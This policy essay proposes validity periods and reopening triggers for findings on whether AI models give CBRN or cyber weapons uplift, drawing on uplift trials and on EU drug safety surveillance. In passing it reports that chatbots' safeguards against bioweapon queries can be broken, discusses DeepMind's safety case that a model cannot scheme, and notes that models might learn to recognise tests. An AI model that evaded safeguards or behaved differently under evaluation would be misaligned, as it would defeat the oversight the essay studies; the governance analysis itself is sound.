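# Expiry dates and post-market surveillance as models for AI weapons-uplift findings

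## Uplift findings and the ways an approval can be limited in time

An *uplift finding* is a recorded conclusion about whether a given AI model gives someone material help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or a serious cyberattack. *Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with a stated baseline, such as internet search alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define it similarly, as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. A finding that the model gives no material uplift is a *clearance*. Like the approval of a medicine or an aircraft design, a clearance rests on tests done at a particular time, and people continue to rely on it long afterwards.

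Uplift is the difference a model makes to what someone can do, so alarming output is a poor guide to it. A model that repeats a textbook passage gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same passage with a search engine in five minutes. But a model may help a beginner a great deal by spotting their mistakes, even if it reveals no secrets.

Someone has to choose the rule for when a difference is *material*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule fixed in advance. Participants with a little scientific training wrote attack plans, which nobody carried out. Some had only public tools, some had the model from the start, and the rest wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the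 model. Uplift counted as material if, on at least one measure, the gain was statistically significant (at the 5% level, after correcting for the number of comparisons) and was at least a tenth of the measure's range, meaning one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised plans. A model that greatly improved existing plans but gave no help with new ones would therefore not count as giving material uplift, though a cautious government might well want a rule that flags such a model.

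### Who makes a finding, and why a state would rely on it

Developers make many of these findings about their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the models in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few specialists needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2. The document therefore contains both a finding of uplift and a clearance. Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third scored it zero.

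Outside evaluators also take part. The Amazon researchers behind the threshold framework worked with a separate firm, Nemesys Insights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that AI companies be assessed by independent auditors with no direct financial stake in them. Governments also have their own evaluators. The pilot trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and compared employees who had an AI model with others who had only the internet.

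Suppose a group of states agreed to ban AI assistance with weapons, and each promised to keep models that give material uplift out of use. Inspectors can count missiles or seal a chemical plant, but they cannot tell from a model's files how much it would help a stranger, because that depends on people as well as on the model. Each state would need a test result, and so would the other parties when they wanted to know whether it had kept its promise. They could hardly all run their own trials, which can take months to plan and run, according to the Los Alamos researchers. Domestic law already relies on evaluations. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires them for frontier models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Under a ban the stakes would be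 higher, because a clearance would work as a permission, and someone would have to decide how long it lasts.

### The evidence behind a finding

Three kinds of evidence are common. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, often scored by computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model as an attacker might and judge how much it helps them. In controlled trials, usually called human uplift studies, researchers give some participants the model and others only the comparison tools, then compare the two groups' results.

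Only the trials measure uplift directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, while red-teaming and trials take longer but yield evidence closer to real conditions. Paskov and colleagues add that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed to show that the model caused the result. They also found, in interviews with 16 practitioners, that each new trial needs a new group of people, whereas a benchmark can be rerun on next month's model. This matters for any system of renewals because the best evidence is also the hardest to renew. Anthropic acknowledges that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, saying the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

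Developers can also clear a new model by comparison if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model they have already judged safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the common methods. It saves a great deal of work, but if the older model's clearance turns out to be wrong, every clearance based on comparison with that model immediately loses its support.

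### The object of a clearance

"This model is cleared" can refer to at least three different things, and they age differently.

A clearance can apply to a model's trained parameters, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. This is the strongest kind of clearance, since it holds even if every safeguard fails. It is also the only kind that makes sense for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copies.

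An approval can cover a model's parameters alone or the whole product, meaning the parameters together with the filters, access rules and monitoring around them. The two can differ greatly. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Fable 5 handed most detected cyber requests to an older model, and so performed on cyber tasks much like that older model. The company has kept the arrangement since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos for organisations that apply and qualify. A state could sensibly clear Fable for the public and either refuse Mythos or confine it to approved users. A clearance that named only "the model" would leave unclear which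 form it covered.

The remaining possibility is the model with tools attached. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may coordinate several specialised biology programs across a whole research workflow, creating risks that neither the agent nor the programs pose alone. Testing the model in a chat window would miss these risks. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for approving AI systems, goes further and applies every decision to a *configured system*, meaning the model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. This is precise, but it would produce an enormous number of separate clearances, since every customer may configure the same model differently.

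At the least, a clearance should state which of these it covers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to give the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. Without both facts, nobody can later tell whether the system in use is still the one that passed.

### Two ways to be wrong

A clearance can become false. The model gives material uplift, the record still reads "no material uplift", and the state goes on permitting what it has promised to forbid. (Some clearances are wrong from the day of issue. A later test may expose those too, though only if it is better than the earlier one.)

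The opposite error is a needless re-test or restriction. A *re-test* is a fresh evaluation of a model that already has an uplift finding, and it is needless when the old finding is still sound. It uses money and expert time that could have gone to a model nobody had examined. Needless restriction mostly harms legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic kept the block on riskier areas such as virology and toxicology. If someone had already cleared Fable 5 as a product, whether that clearance still applied would depend on its wording, because the parameters had not changed but a large part of the safeguards had.

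McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need published evidence to avoid both too much and too little caution. A false clearance is a much more serious error than a needless re-test, because it could in the worst case contribute to mass deaths, while a re-test takes months and money. But needless re-tests would be frequent under a strict system, and evaluators busy confirming old results would have less time to find clearances that are no longer valid.

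### Three rules for an approval that ages

A *validity period* is how long an approval or clearance lasts unless someone renews it. An approval with *standing validity* has no end date and holds until an authority changes it. Standing validity normally comes with *reopening triggers*, which are events or evidence that require someone to review the finding without waiting for an end date.

An approval with a validity period lapses if nobody acts, so its holder has a strong incentive to submit new evidence. A standing approval continues until someone reopens it, and that work falls on whoever suspects a problem. That person may lack access to the model, or nobody may suspect the problem at all. However, a validity period can also end a clearance that is still sound, and it gives no protection before the expiry date.

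A further rule is re-assessment at each change to the product. Aviation has a worked-out version for the software tools that engineers use in certification, in a standard called DO-330. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, sets out its three cases:

- If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all unchanged, the old approval carries over.
- If only the surroundings have changed, it carries over provided the applicant shows that the new ones are equivalent.
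- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must have it approved again, after an analysis of which parts of the earlier approval still hold.

A change counts if it affects the link between the tool's output and the certificate's purpose, however small the change looks. The applicant carries the burden of proof. Zietsman uses the comparison to promote his own framework for the documents that govern AI systems, but the aviation rule is useful without that framework.

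Srivastava offers a graded version for AI. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, and how heavily. If the evidence depends critically on a component, a major change to that component makes the evidence invalid, a minor change requires a re-test, and a small patch requires a person to check that the evidence still holds. Where the dependence is slight, a patch or a minor change has no effect. This would spare developers many needless re-tests, but Srivastava concedes that a hundred small patches may add up to a different system without any one of them being large enough to matter. There is also no agreed measure of "large enough", and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the field has reached no consensus on what should trigger re-certification.

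Re-assessment at change also has a more basic limit, because a clearance can become false while the product stays the same, for instance when users find better ways to work with it. Most serious proposals therefore combine rules. Zietsman wants every governing document to list the events that end its validity, a date by which someone must review it even if none of those events occurs, and the person responsible for starting the review. Srivastava's method requires a review when the period ends or a listed component changes, whichever comes first.

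### Where the clock sits

Whichever rule applies, a deadline can set when the permission expires, when the evidence supporting it expires, or when a report is due.

The simplest way to limit an approval in time is to put an expiry date on the permission itself. On that date the model loses its clearance, and under a ban its use would have to stop or shrink until someone renewed the clearance.

A clock on the *evidence* is subtler, because different tests can age at different speeds. Srivastava gives each piece of evidence its own expiry date and then ties the permission to them. If a permission starts on date $s$ and may last at most $L$, and the evidence it depends on expires on dates $e_1, \dots, e_n$, then its end date $p$ must satisfy

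$$p \le \min(s + L,\; e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

In a hypothetical case, a state grants a clearance on 1 March for at most 180 days, which would run to 28 August. The benchmark results behind it remain valid until December, but the red-teaming results expire on 30 June. The clearance therefore ends on 30 June unless someone repeats the red-teaming first. When evidence expires in this scheme, the claim it supported goes back to "Unresolved". This is useful for a ban because it separates a lapsed clearance, where nobody currently knows whether the model gives uplift, from a finding that it does. Srivastava's method is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

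A test result can also be applied to models that did not exist at the time of the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to pursue hidden aims. Under a company rule the reviewers cite, each critical level of capability has an alert threshold. If a model stays below that threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the critical level either. The reviewers object that the company is deliberately trying to increase some of the abilities in question, and recommend always asking how long a safety argument is supposed to last and why. The same objection applies to weapons uplift, because skill in biology and coding is part of what developers sell.

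Under a reporting schedule, someone must review the permission at set times, but it does not lapse when a report falls due. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report covering all its models. The August 2026 report described the position on 15 July, so it did not cover Mythos 5.1, released in September, and its system card had to explain what the new model changed. The value of such a scheme depends on whether someone with the power to act reads the reports.

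Four older systems combine these rules in different ways. The table shows the main pattern in each, using European Union practice for medicines and medical devices.

| Sector | Main rule | Where the clock sits |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Standing validity, usually after one renewal, with reopening triggers | Mainly on reports: companies file safety reports at set intervals |
| Medical devices | Validity period, with renewal | On the permission, with regular safety reports alongside |
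| Aircraft designs | Standing validity with reopening triggers; re-assessment of design changes | On reports of defects; none on the design approval |
| Website security certificates | Short validity period, with withdrawal possible earlier | On the permission, and separately on the evidence that the holder controls the site |

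## How an uplift finding goes out of date

A clearance describes a model as it was during the tests, with particular tools and safeguards, used by particular people. Any of these can change afterwards. The clearance can also be worthless even if nothing has changed, because the tests may have been poor. A state that relies on clearances often could not notice these problems itself, so it needs to know who could notice each one.

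### Changes to the system

Further training is the most obvious reason a finding goes out of date. Developers retrain their models often and sometimes keep the old name. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to organisations that meet its access conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) announced stronger scientific reasoning in June. Customers receive each new version as it comes out, so a clearance for "GPT-Rosalind" would soon cover a model that the original testers had not tested.

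The developer always knows when it has retrained a model, but outsiders may not. Paskov and colleagues heard from researchers who worried that a model could change unannounced in the middle of a study. One had noticed a model refusing more requests than before under the same name, and could no longer get the earlier version to compare. That change probably reduced uplift. Findings can go out of date in either direction, though an increase in uplift is a much greater threat to a ban. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and the developer and the state may never find out.

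A model can also become more useful without any change to its parameters if someone connects it to a database or a specialist program, or lets it compute for longer on each problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, says that even a new user interface could raise or lower uplift. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that other companies may take months to build good tools on top of a new model. A test at launch will miss those tools.

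Some developers of specialised biology programs withhold the details, partly to prevent misuse, but that protection may not last. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such programs from limited published information, and the institute expects agents to get better at it. An AI model's developer can see the tools that run on its own platform, but it may know little about what a customer has built around the model, and nothing about additions to an open-weight copy.

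Learning during deployment would be harder still to track. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before release, so people use the same model the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. A coding assistant might pick up attack techniques from honest security researchers. It might also refuse less and less, because most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. Each conversation would change the model slightly, so there would be no single update to report. Only someone with continuing access to the parameters could track these changes, and frequent testing might teach the model to recognise tests. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that such learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

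Safeguards can fail against attacks that nobody had thought of when the evaluators tested them. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that none of the chatbots tested by researchers at Cisco, a networking company, resisted every attempt. Developers also adjust safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, now puts the same 542 biology questions to a range of models at regular intervals. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly stable results for October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. A document published at launch would not record this change, which did not necessarily make the model more willing to answer dangerous questions. The people who break a safeguard are the first to know that it has failed, while developers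 may find out from their monitoring and outsiders from repeated tests like SecureBio's.

### People get more out of the same model

*Elicitation* means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra computing or further training. Better elicitation can raise uplift even if the developer never changes the model again. The best public evidence of how large this effect can be comes from a study that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran with SecureBio and university researchers.

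In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience difficult problems to solve at a computer. The problems came from eight sets of biology tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with the models or without them.

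The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" for participants with AI is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. The odds of a correct answer are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, so the accuracy of about 5% without AI gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, in line with the paper's "over 17%". So accuracy rose about three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is far above 1, which would mean no difference. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

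The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, participants with AI averaged 0.25 out of 1, while the best model alone scored 0.49. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, the scores were 0.42 and 0.61. On both tests, a participant who copied the best model's answers would have beaten the average participant. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where participants with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. The models alone could also have scored higher with better prompts, because the researchers used simple ones without worked examples. A 2025 test of novices using these models could therefore have produced much lower scores than a test of the same models a year later with better-informed users.

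Researchers who discover a better way to use a model tend to publish it, but someone planning an attack would have strong reason to keep it secret.

Users also improve with practice. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI might gain little from it at first, but succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Nobody announces this kind of change, and no developer or government is responsible for it. Only a new trial with new participants would detect it, and a trial that trains people for a few hours and measures them once might still miss gradual improvement.

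### A laboratory trial with a different answer

The largest trial of physical laboratory work produced a very different result. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, using safe stand-ins for the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Seventy-seven had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Everyone worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who scored the results did not know which group each participant was in.

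The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Chance easily explains this difference (P = 0.759).

There were also signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small hindrance to a substantial help.

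The earlier pilot at Los Alamos was much smaller. On their first attempt, three of five employees with an AI model completed a three-day laboratory procedure, compared with one of five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without it. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and laboratory staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

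The Active Site and Scale AI trials both took place in mid-2025, and participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the large difference in results must come mostly from the tasks and the scoring. A model can supply the information and reasoning needed to answer a hard question, but laboratory work also requires manual skill, and a beginner may not recognise bad advice until an experiment has failed. The laboratory scoring was also harsher. Zhang and colleagues scored many separate answers, while the main laboratory result depended on nine people who completed everything. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed that result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, concludes that AI may help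 novices far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The two results would age very differently. The models can't be cleared on the computer tasks, because they already gave large uplift. That finding should last well, since people seldom forget how to use a model. But stronger safeguards could reduce the uplift, and so could a higher baseline once better models are available to everyone. The laboratory result could support a clearance, at least for novices. How long it would hold depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better models might not help them much, and the result might even apply to next year's models. But if the models gave them bad advice, the result would be out of date as soon as the advice improved.

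### Bad hands or bad advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one decision that participants had to make at a computer before starting the hands-on part of a task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 finished the task, which made lack of skill at the bench look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, at most 29 people went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. If 29 did, the success rate for the hands-on part would be 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

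Rodriguez and colleagues also report that mid-2025 models made serious mistakes that 2026 models do not, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often gave wrong answers at this stage, so the new analysis mostly changes how much weight those errors deserve. The analysis covers one task and cannot show that people with a correct plan would have succeeded, but it does make extending the 2025 result to newer models risky.

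Other evidence also suggests that a lack of laboratory skill is not a reliable safeguard. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI succeeded. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a defence.

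It is less clear that the participants just needed more practice with AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, which suggests that they missed something useful. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more successful at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to check. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

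### Findings that were never true

Better tests can also show that an old clearance was wrong from the start, and new tests appear steadily. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because older tests that used images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several tests in OpenAI's latest safety documentation that were new to him, including one in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow. Developers did not run these tests on models they released earlier. Running them now requires access to the old versions, which developers do not always keep available.

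A clearance can be false from the start if too few people took part in the trial. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Under a rule that demands statistical significance, like that of Gupta and colleagues, a trial with so little chance of detecting an effect will tend to clear a model regardless of what the model can do. Hong and colleagues avoid this mistake by claiming only that effects larger than about 2.6-fold are unlikely on a typical task, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

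The wording of a clearance sometimes determines whether a later finding of uplift makes it out of date or shows that it was always false. Suppose the record reads "novices in mid-2025 gained no material uplift from this model", and a year later novices do gain it, using better prompts. The record was true when written and is now out of date. If it instead reads "this model cannot give novices material uplift", it was false from the start, because the model could already do so and the testers had failed to draw it out. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they might do a few years after a model's release. A trial measures only how well users do at the time, which limits its use in deciding on a ban, since bans are mainly about the future.

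The remedies also differ. If a finding was once true but has decayed, repeating the old test with current users and tools may show the change. If the old test failed to measure something relevant, repeating it will produce the same wrong answer with a newer date. A renewal rule that let developers resubmit the same test every year would therefore catch findings that had decayed but not those that were wrong from the start.

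Published cases of a developer changing its conclusion about a model it had not retrained are hard to find. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology filters, it changed what the product would answer, not its earlier judgement of the model's abilities. The re-reading of the Active Site trial comes closest, but outsiders did it, and it did not change the headline result. One likely reason for the scarcity is that developers usually publish their assessments at launch and have moved on to a newer model by the time better evidence arrives. The lack of published revisions is therefore weak evidence that old clearances are still correct.

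### From fieldwork to publication

The last session of the Active Site trial was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, exactly 180 days later. A clearance that lasted 180 days from the end of testing would have expired on the day the evidence for it came out. The Scale AI study was about halfway through data collection when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and it came out in February 2026, some nine months after that release.

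Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, counted four frontier model releases during its eight weeks. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing mixture of models and has no separate result for any of them. Between the last session and publication, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

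The lag matters, even though it does not make a finding about an old model false, because people use such findings to judge newer models, and most users may have switched to those by publication. A faster write-up would remove only part of the delay, since preparing the Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

In his METR post, Righetti argues that trials are still worth running. This one gave decision-makers a measured baseline for what novices can do unaided, which experts had disputed. It also corrected forecasts that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. The baseline should make later results easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the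 trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.

Righetti says the trial directly tested only one danger, a novice doing laboratory work, and that a study of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run. The trial may also have understated how much the models could help people who had learned to use them well. He therefore wants decision-makers to weigh trials alongside other evidence.

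He proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat on each new model. The Los Alamos researchers similarly think that a trial for every release is not viable. Money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can run such trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's estimate for LAB-Bench, and adding another model costs little once participants are in place.

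Even if trials were run every six months, a false clearance could still stand for months. Righetti accepts this where the developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. He excludes releases that can't be reversed, such as open-weight models.

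## How medicine approvals are reopened by safety reports

A medicine's chemistry stays the same after approval, so its approval goes out of date mainly because people learn more about it. Much of what they learn concerns side effects too rare or too slow to show up in the trials. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. If no case appears, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. Regulators therefore approve drugs knowing that wider use will probably reveal something new, and they rely on *post-market surveillance*, the organised collection and review of evidence about a product after it is in use.

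### From the clinic to the database

Suppose a woman in Portugal starts a new blood-pressure drug and six weeks later develops an inflamed liver. Her doctor suspects the drug and reports the case to the national medicines authority, though the patient could also have reported it herself. The report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, without proof that the drug was responsible.

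In *spontaneous reporting*, the authority learns of a case because someone noticed it, suspected a drug and chose to report it. But drug companies must report the serious cases they learn of within 15 days and the others within 90.

Every report goes into EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In its evaluation of EU medicines law, the European Commission (2023) counted 1.8 million reports of suspected reactions in 2020. A doctor may see only one case of a reaction in a whole career, but the database groups it with similar cases from other countries. Staff code each reaction in a standard vocabulary, so that "hepatitis" and "liver inflammation" count as the same reaction. They also remove duplicate reports.

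### The proportional reporting ratio

With so many reports, a computer has to make the first pass. It looks for *disproportionality*, which means that a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose the database holds these reports:

| | Liver inflammation | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | $a = 20$ | $b = 980$ | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | $c = 500$ | $d = 99{,}500$ | 100,000 |

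The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/1{,}000}{500/100{,}000} = \frac{0.02}{0.005} = 4.$$

Liver inflammation makes up four times as large a share of reports about the new drug as of reports about everything else. There are 20 such reports, compared with the five expected at the background share. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is a poor explanation. A single case among 50 reports would also give a ratio of 4, but with an interval from about 0.6 to 28, which is why screening rules also set a minimum number of cases.

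In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed a rule that many others adopted: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. EudraVigilance now uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, $ad/bc$, which is 4.06 here.

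The ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver inflammation four times as likely. The database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a risk from it. Some patients may also have already had liver disease, or been taking something else that caused the inflammation. Publicity distorts the ratio too. If a newspaper story made doctors four times as likely to report liver trouble with this drug as with any other, the ratio would rise to about 4 even if the drug were harmless.

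The ratio can also fall when the liver risk hasn't changed. Suppose the new drug causes a harmless rash, and 1,000 people report it. The 20 liver cases are now 20 out of 2,000 reports, and the ratio drops from 4 to 2.

Evans and colleagues tried their rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in the British database, and it flagged 481 combinations of drug and reaction. Seventy per cent were side effects that doctors already recognised, 13% probably came from the disease under treatment, and the remaining 17% needed further investigation. The high share of known side effects means the method finds real ones. But a regulator who withdrew every flagged drug would mostly be acting on risks already listed in the drugs' leaflets.

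### Validation, assessment and action

A human reviewer therefore reads the cases next, checking whether the leaflet already mentions the reaction, whether the timing makes sense and whether the reaction had another likely cause. A patient who recovers after stopping the drug and falls ill again on restarting it provides much stronger evidence than one who took it for years before falling ill. A *signal* is information suggesting a new risk, or a change in a known one, that is strong enough to justify investigation. If the cases support the signal, the reviewer *validates* it.

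A lead country or an appointed member of the EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) then has 30 days to confirm that the signal deserves the committee's attention. The PRAC, which began work in 2012, includes experts from every member state and representatives of patients and health professionals. It usually asks the company for its own data, often with a 60-day deadline. It may also look at trials, published research and health records. This is the first stage at which anyone tries to establish whether the drug causes the reaction and how often.

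The committee can close the matter, ask for a study or recommend one of several measures. In the imaginary liver case, the mildest measure would be to add a line to the leaflet and the instructions to doctors. A restriction might exclude patients with liver disease or require regular blood tests. Suspension takes the drug off the market until the company resolves the problem, and revocation ends the approval. A company can also withdraw a drug voluntarily, and often does when it expects the decision to go against it.

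The PRAC mostly makes recommendations, and other bodies make the binding decisions, which adds time. If a company objects to an opinion from the EMA's main medicines committee, it has 60 days to give its grounds and the committee has another 60 to reconsider, so an appeal can add about four months. The agreed text of a new medicines directive, which the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, lets authorities and companies impose urgent restrictions on their own initiative in emergencies.

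Most safety signals lead to mild measures. Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published between 2008 and 2019. Of the 413 that the agency had resolved by the end of 2021, 78% led to some action, nearly always a change to the label. Having mild measures available makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because a mistaken warning does far less harm than a mistaken withdrawal. A clearance under a weapons ban would need similar intermediate measures, such as tighter access during a re-test. If officials could only keep the clearance or revoke it, they would have good reason to put off reopening it.

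Regulators sometimes reopen approvals before any patient is known to have been harmed. In 2018 they learned that some blood-pressure medicines contained nitrosamines, impurities that probably cause cancer. According to the European Commission evaluation, the Commission asked the EMA to review the whole class and later extended the review to other medicines. Authorities set temporary limits and suspended products that exceeded them. Waiting for reports of harm would not have worked, because the cancers might have taken decades to appear and no doctor could have traced one to a particular batch of tablets. The new limits risked causing shortages, so the EMA set up a procedure for allowing higher levels in critical medicines.

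### Periodic reports

People can notice signals at any time, but the EU also requires companies to review their drugs on a schedule, in *periodic safety update reports*. In each report, the company estimates how many people have used the drug, gathers new evidence from around the world, and assesses whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The PRAC or a national authority reviews the report and can recommend any of the measures above.

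Under the default schedule, a company reports every six months for the first two years after a drug goes on sale, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. The early reports come close together because that is when the number of users grows fastest and regulators know least. The EMA also keeps a public list that sets a different interval for many active substances. A substance with an unsettled safety question may need a report every six months, while a long-established one may not need one for more than a decade. Companies selling the same substance report on the same dates, so regulators can assess all the evidence together.

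The approval stands in the meantime. If a company misses a reporting deadline, the authority can fine it or take action against the approval, but patients don't immediately lose their medicine. This kind of schedule suits products that many people depend on.

Companies must tell regulators about an urgent new safety problem within three working days, without waiting for the next periodic report. Otherwise, a problem that appeared just after one report could go unreported for three years, plus the 90 days that the company has to write the next one.

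The variable reporting interval is the useful idea for AI models. An authority could require frequent reports on a newly released model and less frequent ones once its use had settled. However, it would have to be more willing than a medicines regulator to shorten the interval again, because an old model can become more dangerous as people find better ways of using it, which seldom happens with an old drug.

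### Cases that nobody reports

Most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with an independent count of cases. The median share of cases that went unreported was 94%. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

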